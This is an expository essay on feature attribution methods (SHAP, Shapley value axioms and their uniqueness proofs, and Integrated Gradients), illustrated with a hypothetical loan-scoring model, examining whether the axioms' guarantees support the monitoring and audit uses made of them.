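# What the axioms of feature attribution guarantee, and whether the guarantees hold for deployed models

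## Feature attribution and the argument from its axioms

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by dividing it among the model's inputs. If a lender's model gives an applicant a low score, an attribution method assigns each input a number, such as the points lost to income or to existing debt. The two best-known methods are SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one.

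Researchers usually defend these methods with a mathematical proof. They choose axioms, which are properties they think any attribution should have, and prove that only one method satisfies them all. One such axiom is that the attributions add up to the whole amount being explained. Firms and software vendors rely on these proofs when they use attributions to monitor or audit models, or to give people explanations that the law requires. Several steps lie between the theorem and the deployed model, and a small example makes them easier to see.

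### Dividing a loan score

A model is a function f that takes a list of features, such as incomes, pixels or words, and returns a number. Its prediction for a particular input x is f(x). For models that choose among several classes, the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) takes f to be the raw score of one class, so that there is still a single number to divide among the features.

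A hypothetical lender scores applicants with a model that has two features, income and debt, both in thousands of pounds. The score starts at 600. It gains 2 points for every thousand of income, loses 4 for every thousand of debt, and loses a further 60 if debt exceeds half of income. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 20 scores 520. The lender's cut-off is 580, so the applicant gets no loan.

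A score of 520 can be explained only by comparing it with what the score might have been instead. The comparison point is called the baseline. If the lender compares the applicant with a typical customer who has an income of 40, a debt of 10 and a score of 640, the gap to explain is −120 points. A baseline can also be the average of the data, a set of past customers or, for an image model, a blurred copy of the picture.

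Splitting the gap requires the output the model would return if it had only some of the applicant's details. A coalition is a subset of the features that the method treats as present, while it treats the rest as absent. The value function v(S) gives the model's output for each coalition S. Here, it replaces each absent feature with the typical customer's value.

| Features present | Income fed to the model | Debt fed to the model | v(S) |
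|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40 | 10 | 640 |
| income | 30 | 10 | 620 |
| debt | 40 | 20 | 600 |
| income and debt | 30 | 20 | 520 |

If income is added first, it lowers the score by 20 points, and debt then lowers it by 100. If debt is added first, it lowers the score by 40, and income then lowers it by 80. The 60-point penalty applies only when income is low and debt is high, so it is counted toward whichever feature is added second. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for cooperative games, averages each feature's effect over all the orders. The resulting attributions are −50 for income and −70 for debt. They add up to the total change of −120, a property called completeness, efficiency or local accuracy.

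Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, describe a whole class of methods with this additive form. Each such method replaces the model, for one prediction, with a little linear formula:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₘzₘ

Here z₁ is 1 if the first feature is present and 0 if it is absent, φ₁ is that feature's attribution, and φ₀ is the baseline output. In the loan example, g correctly gives 640 with no features present and 520 with all of them present. It is less accurate when only some are present. With only income present, g gives 590, but the true value is 620. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable because the method reduces one number per coalition to one number per feature. With 20 features, it reduces more than a million values to 20.

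These numbers depend on two choices made before any axiom applied. One is the baseline. If the same applicant is compared with a customer who has the same income but no debt, and whose score is 660, the gap becomes −140, with all of it attributed to debt and none to income. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. From a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets half the credit, but from (1, 0), the second input gets all of it. Both attributions are correct, but they explain different comparisons. This is why *SHAP Baselines for Explainability*, part of the documentation for Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, warns customers that the choice of baseline is "crucial".

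The other choice is the value function, v. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that one must specify v before applying Shapley values to a model. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the lender has to replace a missing debt with something. It could use the debt of one typical customer, average over the debts of many past customers, or average only over the debts of past customers with a similar income. The two averages generally give different attributions when features are correlated, as income and debt surely are.

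### Attributions, counterfactuals, causes and accuracy

An attribution of −50 to income does not mean that a typical income would have raised the applicant's score by 50 points, to 570, which would still be a refusal. Raising this applicant's income to 40 also removes the penalty and lifts the score to 600, which is enough for the loan. The −50 is an average over two orders, and no actual change to the application changes the score by exactly that amount. The pair (−50, −70) therefore doesn't show what would have changed the decision. That requires a counterfactual explanation, which names a change to the input that produces a different result, such as "with a debt of 15 instead of 20, you would have had the loan."

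A causal effect is also different from an attribution. If the applicant really did start earning more, they might also pay down some debt. The value function above ignores this because it changes one input and holds the other fixed. The model may also have learned a pattern that isn't causal. For example, it might lower the scores of people who had recently moved house. An attribution could measure the points lost without showing whether moving house makes anyone less likely to repay. Sarpong and Commey describe most attribution methods as computing associations relative to a chosen reference. The results become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and researchers seldom state those assumptions.

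Attributions also don't measure whether the model is accurate. If this applicant would have repaid in full, the score of 520 was a mistake, but −50 and −70 divide it just as exactly as they would divide a correct score. A method called SAGE does address accuracy, by changing the value function so that v(S) measures how well the model predicts across a whole dataset when it has only the features in S. SAGE uses the same averaging to divide predictive performance among the features, so its results describe the whole dataset and not any single applicant.

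Product documentation tends to conflate these things. AWS's *Model Explainability* presents an explanation as helping people understand "the cause of a prediction", and its sample questions include why a model turned down a loan and why it made an incorrect prediction. Why a prediction was incorrect depends partly on the true outcome, which is not in f, the baseline or the value function of the loan example.

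### The argument in six premises

Banks use these methods heavily. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms, run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), in which 81% of the firms using AI employed some explainability method. SHAP, at 64%, was the second most popular. Hospitals use attributions to show clinicians which measurements raised a patient's predicted risk. Software vendors sell attribution tools, and AWS recommends its own for "auditing and meeting regulatory requirements". Regulators have to decide what such explanations are worth, and the FCA's *Credit where credit is due* (2025) studies how to explain AI's role in credit decisions.

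The reasoning that would justify all this confidence rarely appears in one piece. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. The axioms are what a good explanation needs.
2. Only one method satisfies them.
3. Axioms stated for a game also hold for the model.
4. The properties license the conclusions that users draw.
5. The software computes the values that the theorem describes.
6. The function that the method explains is the system in use.

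*Conclusion:* operators and auditors can rely on the attributions for monitoring and audit.

The conclusion depends on all six. If one fails, the arithmetic still holds (−50 and −70 still make −120), but the numbers may support much less than an auditor wants to conclude from them.

Premise 2, the uniqueness claim, is the one with a proof. Lundberg and Lee's theorem states that "only one possible explanation model" of the additive form has local accuracy and two further properties, and that its coefficients are the Shapley values. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the Shapley framework the only feature attribution method with the properties it lists, and AWS's *Feature Attributions that Use Shapley Values* makes much the same claim. Both leave out Lundberg and Lee's condition that the result holds for a given way of turning "present" and "absent"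 into something the model can read, which means that v must already be fixed. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that researchers fix v in many ways, with very different results, and conclude that this makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". That seems a little strong, because for any fixed v the theorem still shows that every other way of combining the coalition values breaks an axiom, even though it doesn't determine which v to use.

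Many researchers use Shapley values because of the axioms. *TopoSHAP* (2026), which extends Shapley values to networks that process relations among groups of objects, attributes their adoption in explainable machine learning to the axioms and chooses them for that reason. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) describes uniqueness as a "coveted" property but argues that the four standard axioms are often too restrictive for explaining models. In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) would keep completeness as the critical axiom, since it ties the attributions to the quantity under study, but they see little justification for the others in this setting. If they are right, premise 1 is reduced to completeness and premise 2 fails, because completeness alone does not single out one method. In the loan example, always putting income in first gives −20 and −100,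 which also add up to −120.

Il Idrissi and colleagues also supply the main reason to doubt premise 3, the step from games to models. They observe that the axioms govern only how a method combines the coalition values, not where those values come from, so a good combining rule cannot make up for a badly chosen value function. One axiom gives zero to a null player, a player in the game whose joining never changes v(S). *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* states the corresponding property for the model itself, that a feature gets zero if it never changes the prediction. The two properties are easy to confuse because their wording is so similar, but the second holds only for some value functions. Sundararajan and Najmi found that existing approaches can give non-zero attributions to features that the model does not reference.

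Premise 4 concerns how people use the attributions. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, who applied Shapley values to individual predictions years before SHAP, claimed in 2010 that the axioms together ensure that "any effect the features might have" on a classifier's output will show up in the contributions. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) quotes and disputes this claim, arguing that the size of a feature's Shapley value need not track the feature's importance. Much depends on the end task, which is the question the user wants the attribution to answer. For a college admissions model, AWS suggests that attributions could help determine whether grades or test scores were "most responsible" for its predictions. No axiom mentions responsibility, so somebody has to show that the feature with the larger attribution is the more responsible one, in the sense the college intends.

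AWS explains that a model with 50 features has 2⁵⁰ coalitions, over a quadrillion, and that evaluating them all is impractical, so its product SageMaker Clarify approximates Shapley values. Yet AWS's *Bias and Explainability*, guidance for public-sector organisations, states that SHAP "can guarantee consistency and local accuracy" because it considers all possible combinations of inputs. Local accuracy can survive the approximation, since Kernel SHAP, the algorithm Clarify uses, can constrain the attributions to sum to the correct total. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every coalition, the feature's attribution does not fall. The proof of this applies to exact values, which Clarify does not compute for a model with 50 features.

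Premise 6 is a substantive assumption, because the theorem is about one function f, and a lending decision may depend on a score, a cut-off, a fraud check and a member of staff who can overrule all of them. The lender may also have retrained the model since the last audit, and it may not know f well. In the Bank of England survey, third parties supplied a third of all AI use cases, and 46% of firms reported only a "partial understanding" of the AI they use.

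## What the Shapley axioms say and what the uniqueness theorem proves

The proof behind premise 2 comes from game theory and does not involve a model. A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a function v that gives the worth of every coalition, with v(∅) = 0 for the empty coalition. The loan example becomes such a game once the lender subtracts the baseline score of 640 from every row of the table. Income alone is then worth −20, debt alone −40, and the two together −120.

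When Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953, he wanted to measure what a game is worth to each person who is about to play it. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The players arrive one at a time, in a random order, and each receives whatever the coalition gains at that moment. The average over all n! orders is the permutation form of the Shapley value:

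φᵢ(v) = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)], summed over all orders, where P is the set of players who arrive before i.

Many orders put the same players before i. Grouping those orders together gives the subset form:

φᵢ(v) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all coalitions S that do not contain i.

The factorials count the orders in which players can arrive. The members of S can arrive before i in |S|! ways, and the other players can arrive after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. With three players, the weights are 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining each of the other two alone, and 1/3 for joining both.

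A random order of arrival is only one way to divide the proceeds. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, try a simpler rule that gives each player the average worth of the coalitions that include them. In their example, players 1, 2 and 3 are worth 1, 2 and 4 alone. The pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} are worth 3, 5 and 7, and all three players together are worth 8. The rule gives the players 4.25, 5 and 6, which adds up to 15.25, almost twice the 8 there is to share. Player 1 also adds exactly 1 to every coalition, yet would get a larger share if player 2 became more productive.

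Four axioms rule out results like these:

- Completeness: the players' values sum to v(N).
- Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).
- Null player: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S, then φᵢ(v) = 0.
- Linearity: for any two games v and w with the same players, and any numbers a and b, φᵢ(av + bw) = aφᵢ(v) + bφᵢ(w).

Many papers call the null player axiom the dummy axiom. Shapley used three axioms. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, one of them covers both completeness and null players, and the linearity axiom concerns only sums of games. The three-player game above has the values 1, 2.5 and 4.5 under any of these versions.

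### The uniqueness proof

The proof builds every game out of simple ones. In the unanimity game for a group R, a coalition is worth 1 if it contains everyone in R, and 0 otherwise. The axioms allow only one way to divide this 1 among the players. Anyone outside R is a null player and gets 0. Any two members of R are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get the same amount, and by completeness each gets 1/|R|.

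Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games. There are 2ⁿ − 1 unanimity games, one for each non-empty coalition, and none is a weighted sum of the others. A game is a list of 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, so exactly one set of weights reproduces it. Each coalition's weight is its worth minus the weights of all the smaller coalitions inside it, so the weights can be calculated from the smallest coalitions upwards. By linearity, each player's value is the same weighted sum of that player's shares in the unanimity games. The axioms therefore allow at most one rule, and the Shapley formula is that rule because it satisfies all four.

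In a game with v(∅) = 0, v(1) = 2, v(2) = 3 and v(1,2) = 9, the weights are 2 for player 1 alone, 3 for player 2 alone, and 9 − 2 − 3 = 4 for the pair. Each player gets their own weight and half of the pair's, so player 1 gets 2 + 2 = 4 and player 2 gets 3 + 2 = 5. The permutation form gives the same value for player 1, who adds 2 when arriving first and 9 − 3 = 6 when arriving second, for an average of 4.

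In the loan example, the weights are −20 for income, −40 for debt and −60 for the pair. The −60 is the lender's penalty for a debt above half of income. Symmetry and completeness split it into −30 for each feature, so the attributions are −50 for income and −70 for debt. The split is equal only because, with this baseline, the penalty requires both features to be present.

### What each axiom excludes

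The uniqueness result needs all of the axioms. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that for any two of symmetry, null player and additivity, some rule other than the Shapley value satisfies those two and violates the third. The result is therefore a persuasive argument for Shapley values only if every axiom is persuasive.

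Without completeness, one alternative is the Banzhaf value, which political scientists use to measure voting power. It averages a player's marginal contributions with equal weight on every coalition:

βᵢ(v) = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all coalitions S that do not contain i.

In a unanimity game for three players, a player adds 1 only when both of the others are already there, which is one of the four coalitions the others can form. Each player's Banzhaf value is therefore 1/4, which leaves a quarter of the total unassigned. The Shapley value is 1/3 each. In a unanimity game with ten players, the Banzhaf values sum to 10/512, or about 2% of the total. Banzhaf values can also sum to more than the total. If any two of three players are enough to win, each has a Banzhaf value of 1/2, and the values sum to 1.5 instead of 1. With two players, the Banzhaf and Shapley formulas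 give the same values, so the lender would get −50 and −70 from either.

The Banzhaf value also has a uniqueness theorem. Gevaert and Saeys describe semivalues, a class of rules that average a player's marginal contributions using weights that depend only on the size of the coalition. The Banzhaf value is the only semivalue that satisfies 2-efficiency, which means that if two players merge into one, the merged player's value is the sum of their old ones. The Shapley value lacks this property. Suppose a penalty applies only when income, card debt and loan debt are all present. The Shapley value assigns 2/3 of the penalty to the two debts together, but only 1/2 if the lender records them as a single feature. The Banzhaf value assigns them 1/2 either way. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise either method as the only one with a certain list of desirable properties.

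Without symmetry, a rule can average over orders of arrival with any unequal weights. If player 1 always arrives first in the game worth 9, the values are 2 and 7. Asymmetric Shapley values use such weights, for example to put causes before their effects. Without the null player axiom, a rule can split the total equally among all players, including any who contribute nothing. Here each player would get 4.5. Without linearity, a rule can split the total equally among the players who aren't null. That also gives 4.5 each here, and it satisfies the other three axioms, but it ignores that player 2 is worth more alone.

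### From linearity to consistency

Linearity is the hardest of the four axioms to motivate, because it concerns sums of games that nobody may ever play. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity* (Young, 1982), a working paper whose result appeared in a journal in 1985, uses strong monotonicity instead of assuming linearity. Strong monotonicity requires that if a player's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in game v as in game w, the player's value is also at least as large in v as in w. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies strong monotonicity, completeness and symmetry. Linearity and the null player axiom follow from these three conditions.

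The game worth 9 illustrates the argument. Strong monotonicity, applied in both directions, means that a player with the same marginal contributions in two games has the same value in both. Player 1's marginal contributions are 2 and 6. They stay the same if we remove player 2's separate weight of 3, which leaves a game where player 1 alone is worth 2, player 2 alone is worth 0, and the pair is worth 6. Player 2's marginal contributions in that game are 0 and 4, and they stay the same if we also remove player 1's separate weight of 2. The pair is then worth 4 and neither player is worth anything alone, so by symmetry and completeness each gets 2. Player 2 therefore gets 2 in the middle game, which leaves 4 of the 6 for player 1. Player 1 also gets 4 in the original game, so player 2 gets the remaining 5.

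Young's proof really uses the condition that a player's value depends only on the player's own marginal contributions. He remarked that this condition seems "only slightly stronger than the dummy axiom itself". For explanations, it's also easier to defend than linearity. For example, if a lender retrains its model and debt now lowers the score by more in every coalition, an auditor would be alarmed to see debt's attribution shrink.

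Lundberg and Lee brought Young's version into machine learning. Their first property, local accuracy, is completeness. The second, missingness, gives zero to any feature that is missing from the input, such as a word that doesn't occur in the document. It resembles the null player axiom but is much weaker. It doesn't constrain the loan applicant's attributions, because the applicant has both an income and a debt. The third, consistency, is strong monotonicity applied to two models instead of two games.

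Symmetry is missing from this list. Lundberg and Lee write that one of Young's three axioms is redundant in their setting, and they keep the other two, so they must mean symmetry. But Hart (1990), in the survey *Advances in Value Theory*, notes that Young's proof uses symmetry "in an essential way", and suggests dropping it to study other rules, such as weighted Shapley values. The loan example also shows that symmetry is needed. A rule that always adds income first gives attributions of −20 and −100, which satisfy local accuracy, and missingness doesn't apply. Each attribution is a single marginal contribution, so it can't fall when a change of model lowers none of that feature's marginal contributions. This rule therefore has all three properties as Lundberg and Lee word them, but it isn't the Shapley value. Their theorem is correct once symmetry is added.

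Lundberg and Lee's theorem assumes an additive form, which has no terms for combinations of features, and a value function, which they fix through a rule for representing absent features that they call the simplified input mapping. They choose a particular mapping, based on conditional expectations, by an argument separate from the theorem. They prove that for a given model, input, value function and additive form, only one symmetric rule for combining the coalition values has local accuracy and consistency.

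### Whether explanations need these properties

Premise 1 is that a good explanation needs to satisfy the axioms. Shapley had in mind players who are people and care what they receive. Features such as income and debt receive nothing, so defenders of the axioms need a reason other than fairness between players.

Sarpong and Commey give a good general reason to state axioms. Whether a method satisfies an axiom is settled by proof, and the answer holds for every dataset and model. When two methods disagree about a prediction, asking which is correct is usually unproductive, but one can ask which axioms each satisfies and choose between those axioms. This reason doesn't favour Shapley's axioms over others, and Sarpong and Commey treat the choice as a modelling decision.

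The best argument for completeness is probably that the parts of a divided gap must add up to the whole. A lender that wants to know where 120 points went needs a list of amounts, in points, that adds up to 120. Without completeness, the total can be far too low or too high, as the Banzhaf totals of 2% and 150% show.

The objection is that some of the gap may not belong to any single feature. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, see no clear reason to expect importance to be additive, especially when features interact. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) extends the objection to correlated features. In the loan example, the lender could report −20 for income, −40 for debt and −60 for the combination. That report is also complete, and it shows the applicant that half the gap comes from the combination, which −50 for income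 and −70 for debt would not show.

Kumar and colleagues also consider models that aren't additive, where all d features can get the same attribution, f(x)/d. For example, suppose a model multiplies three independent features, each with mean zero, and the value function replaces absent features with random draws and averages the results. The average output is then zero until all three features are present, so the game is a multiple of a unanimity game. For the input (10, 1, 1) the output is 10, and each feature gets 10/3, although the first is ten times as large as the others. This is defensible, because removing any one of the three features makes the average output zero. But the equal attributions don't show a user which input was unusual.

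Completeness also makes attributions depend on what counts as a feature. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with features A and B, then add C, an exact copy of B. Under a conditional value function, B and C carry the same information. Adding C reduces the weight on A's effect when it joins first from one half to one third, even though the model behaves the same on all real data. They imagine two fairness audits of the same function getting different figures because only one includes the copy.

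One response is to keep completeness but stop requiring a single number per feature. Gevaert and Saeys's framework includes interaction indices, which assign numbers to groups of features as well as to single features. The −60 could then appear as a joint entry. This makes the explanation longer, since 20 features have 190 pairs, before counting larger groups. It also abandons the additive form that Lundberg and Lee's theorem assumes.

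Kumar and colleagues regard linearity as mathematically convenient and say that it suits additive models. An objection that predates machine learning is that two people who play two games at once can use one as leverage in the other, so the combined game may be worth more or less to them than the sum of the two games' separate values. This objection depends on players who can bargain, so it has little force for features such as income and debt. Linearity may be easier to defend for models than for games. If a lender averages the scores of two models, it seems natural that the attributions should average too. Hart interprets additivity for games in a similar way, saying that if a coin toss decides which of two games the players will play, a player's value before the toss should be the average of that player's values in the two games.

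However, linearity covers only weighted sums, and a lending decision isn't a weighted sum. Let the output be 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, with the cut-off still at 580. The typical customer is approved, and would still be approved with either the applicant's income or the applicant's debt, but not with both. The attributions for the decision are therefore −1/2 each for income and debt, and no axiom connects them with the −50 and −70 for the score.

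Like Young, Basteck and Huettner (2023) prove that the Shapley value is unique without assuming linearity. They replace additivity with two conditions about cheating, which say that a coalition cannot gain by shifting worth among its own subgroups or by lowering its own worth. Together with completeness, symmetry and the null player axiom, these conditions leave only the Shapley value. This answers the objection that the value is an artefact of a convenient assumption. The result matters less for explaining models, because features cannot cheat, though data suppliers might have a motive to do so if, for example, a firm paid them according to their features' attributions.

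Hart describes a derivation that needs even fewer assumptions, which he and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 1989. It assigns a single number, the potential, to each game, and defines a player's share as the drop in potential when that player leaves. The only requirement is that the shares sum to the worth of the whole game. In the game worth 9, the potential is 2 for player 1 alone and 3 for player 2 alone. If the potential of the full game is P, the shares are P − 3 and P − 2. They sum to 9 only if P = 7, which gives shares of 4 and 5. Anyone who wants a complete division based on marginal contributions to some single quantity is therefore committed to the Shapley value, whether or not they accept linearity.

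The potential also helps with the complaint that the axioms make the explanation of one model depend on comparisons with imaginary ones. Finding a game's potential requires only that game and its subgames, which are the games that remain when some players leave. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved similarly that the usual axioms determine a game's Shapley value even when they are applied only to its subgames and to the sums and differences of those subgames.

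But Verdinelli and Wasserman ask why an importance measure should depend on the subgames, meaning all the smaller models that use only some of the features, when most of those models predict badly. Their setting differs from the loan example because they measure a feature's importance across a whole population, and v is the prediction error of a model restricted to the features in S. The question still applies to the loan example, where a lender that will never score anyone on income alone might wonder why the income-only row of the table counts as much as it does.

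They also say that a Shapley value of 7.2 has no plain meaning, and that a feature with ten times another's value isn't clearly ten times as important. They prefer LOCO ("leave out covariates"), which measures the increase in prediction error when the model does without a feature. In the loan example the unit is clear, since −50 is a number of points, but the value is still an average over two orders of arrival. That is harder to explain to an applicant than an increase in error is to a statistician.

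Verdinelli and Wasserman propose different axioms. A feature should have zero importance if and only if the true regression function, which gives the expected outcome for each input, does not depend on it. Importance should not depend on how the feature correlates with the others. In a linear model, importance should equal the square of the feature's coefficient. The Shapley value violates the first two axioms. If only one feature affects the outcome, with coefficient β, and the other d − 1 features are perfect copies of it, its Shapley value is β²/d, which is small when d is large. Shapley's symmetry axiom requires equal credit for all d features because they predict equally well, whereas Verdinelli and Wasserman's axioms assign β² to the one that affects the outcome.

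A version of LOCO that mathematically removes the correlations satisfies all three of Verdinelli and Wasserman's axioms, but they don't recommend it. They call the correction "a Faustian bargain" because it makes the estimates more biased, and they settle for a slightly modified LOCO that still depends on correlation. They wrote axioms for explanation from scratch and then, for practical reasons, chose a method that breaks one of them. This makes it doubtful that an auditor could choose a method from the axioms alone.

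Lundberg and Lee also defend Shapley values on the grounds that people divide credit in the way their theorem prescribes. They ran two small studies with online workers. In one, 52 participants read about three men who earned money according to the best score any of them achieved in a quiz. The men got 5, 4 and 0 questions right, so together they earned $5, which Shapley values divide into $3, $2 and $0. In the other, 30 participants assigned credit for a sickness score that was 5 with either fever or cough alone, 2 with both and 0 with neither. The most common answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the two competing methods.

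These studies are some evidence that the Shapley value matches people's sense of a reasonable division. But the participants were told to divide credit among the inputs, so the studies can't show that people want a division from an explanation. The sickness score illustrates the difference. A patient with both symptoms scores 2, and fever and cough each get an attribution of +1, but the score would rise to 5 if the cough went away.

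## Integrated Gradients and its axioms

Integrated Gradients moves all the features from their baseline values to their actual values together, in very small steps, and tracks how much of the change in output each one produces. The Shapley value instead switches each feature in a single jump. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced Integrated Gradients for neural networks in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). They relied on axioms because they could find no experiment that distinguished a bad attribution method from a bad model. For example, if blacking out the highest-rated pixels lowers a classifier's score, the ratings may be right, or the score may have dropped because the training images had no blacked-out regions.

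The method uses the model's gradient, which is the list of its slopes. The slope ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when feature i alone increases. For an input x and a baseline x′, the attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

As t rises from 0 to 1, the point x′ + t(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope for feature i along that line, and the formula multiplies this average by the feature's change from baseline to input.

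Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let h(t) = f(x′ + t(x − x′)) be the output at time t. By the chain rule, its rate of change is

h′(t) = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)), summed over all features i.

Integrating h′ from 0 to 1 gives h(1) − h(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives the sum of the attributions, which therefore equals f(x) − f(x′).

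### Two complete answers for one function

For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂², with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1. Both features equal t along the straight line from baseline to input, as t goes from 0 to 1. The slope for x₁ is x₂² = t², which integrates to 1/3. The slope for x₂ is 2x₁x₂ = 2t², which integrates to 2/3. Integrated Gradients therefore attributes 1/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂.

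The Shapley value with the same baseline uses only the outputs at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Whichever feature changes second gets the whole 1, so each gets 1/2 when averaged over the two orders. The square has no effect on the Shapley value because x₁x₂² and x₁x₂ are equal at those four points. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy completeness, so that axiom gives no reason to prefer either.

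Integrated Gradients is closely related to the Shapley value. In 1974 Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley extended the Shapley value to games with a continuum of players, and economists used the result to share costs. In that setting, f is the cost of meeting several people's demands, the baseline is zero demand, and each attribution is one person's share of the cost. Integrated Gradients uses the same formula but allows any baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi explain the connection by cutting each feature's change into m equal steps and treating each step as a separate player. The Shapley values of x₁'s steps add up to 5/12 when m = 2 and 0.35 when m = 10, and the total approaches 1/3 as m grows.

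The loan model shows that completeness needs conditions on f. Between the typical customer and the applicant, the slope is 2 for income and −4 for debt everywhere except at the point where the 60-point penalty starts. Integrated Gradients attributes −20 to income and −40 to debt. It assigns the penalty to neither feature because a sudden drop has no slope, so the attributions sum to −60 instead of −120. The outputs of decision tree ensembles change only in such jumps, and Sundararajan and Najmi rule out the method for these models.

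Suppose the lender instead phases the penalty in over the first thousand pounds of debt above half of income. Integrated Gradients then attributes −40 to income and −80 to debt, and these attributions satisfy completeness. A thousand pounds more debt moves the applicant twice as far into the penalty as a thousand pounds less income, so debt gets 40 of the penalty's 60 points. The Shapley values are still −50 for income and −70 for debt.

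Sundararajan and colleagues stated completeness for any function that is continuous everywhere and has a slope almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that these conditions aren't enough, since Cantor's staircase climbs continuously even though its slope is zero almost everywhere. They prove completeness for functions whose steepness is bounded, provided that the slopes exist at almost every point of the path. Most common networks meet the first condition, but the second can fail. For max(x₁, x₂), the slopes in x₁ and x₂ don't exist anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the attributions are undefined.

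### The axioms of the 2017 paper

Sundararajan and colleagues define two sensitivity axioms. Under Sensitivity(a), if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. Sensitivity(b) requires a zero attribution for any feature on which the model's function does not depend, and is the counterpart of the null player axiom for the model itself.

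A method that uses only the slope at the input violates sensitivity(a). The paper's example is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is a common network component that returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. From a baseline of 0 to an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. But the function is flat above x = 1, so the slope at the input is zero and x gets no attribution. Integrated Gradients averages the slope along the path, which is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1.

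Implementation invariance requires identical attributions for any two networks that return the same output for every input. Training can produce different weights that compute the same function, and an explanation of the output shouldn't depend on which weights it produced. Integrated Gradients satisfies the axiom because it uses the gradients of the output with respect to the input, which depend only on the function.

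Two older methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, do not satisfy it. Sundararajan and colleagues compare these networks:

- f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g compute the same function. With baseline (0, 0) and input (3, 1), Integrated Gradients attributes 1.5 and −0.5 to the two inputs for both networks. DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for f, but 2 and −1 for g. DeepLIFT replaces the slope at each unit with the unit's total change in output divided by its total change in input. These ratios don't obey the chain rule, so the result depends on how the network arranges its units.

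Deep SHAP, a fast variant of SHAP for neural networks, has the same problem because it applies the Shapley value layer by layer. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the product x₁x₂x₃, with every feature going from 0 to 1. If the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, Deep SHAP attributes 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 to the three features. If it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, the attributions are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Each feature's Shapley value for the whole function is 1/3.

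The last axiom is symmetry preservation. Two features are symmetric if swapping their values never changes the output. If two symmetric features have the same baseline value and the same input value, they must get the same attribution.

### The uniqueness claim and its counterexamples

The straight line is one of many routes from the baseline to the input. A path method follows one such route and credits each feature with the change in output produced by the change in that feature's value along the route. Sarpong and Commey list several variants, including routes that adapt to the model and routes through blurred versions of an image. Every path method is complete, by the same derivation as before, and also satisfies linearity, sensitivity(b) and implementation invariance.

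Sundararajan and colleagues argued in two steps that Integrated Gradients is unique. First, they claimed that only path methods have those four properties, citing a theorem about cost sharing that Eric Friedman published in 2004. Second, they claimed that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. They acknowledged that if a method may average over several paths, the single-baseline Shapley value also satisfies all the axioms, because it averages over the n! paths that change one feature at a time. They preferred the single path because it takes much less computation and avoids odd mixtures of the input and the baseline.

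Both steps turned out to be wrong. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found that Friedman's theorem doesn't apply to neural networks. The theorem assumes that costs never fall as demand rises and that nobody's share is negative. A network's output can fall as an input rises, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative, and this permits paths that double back.

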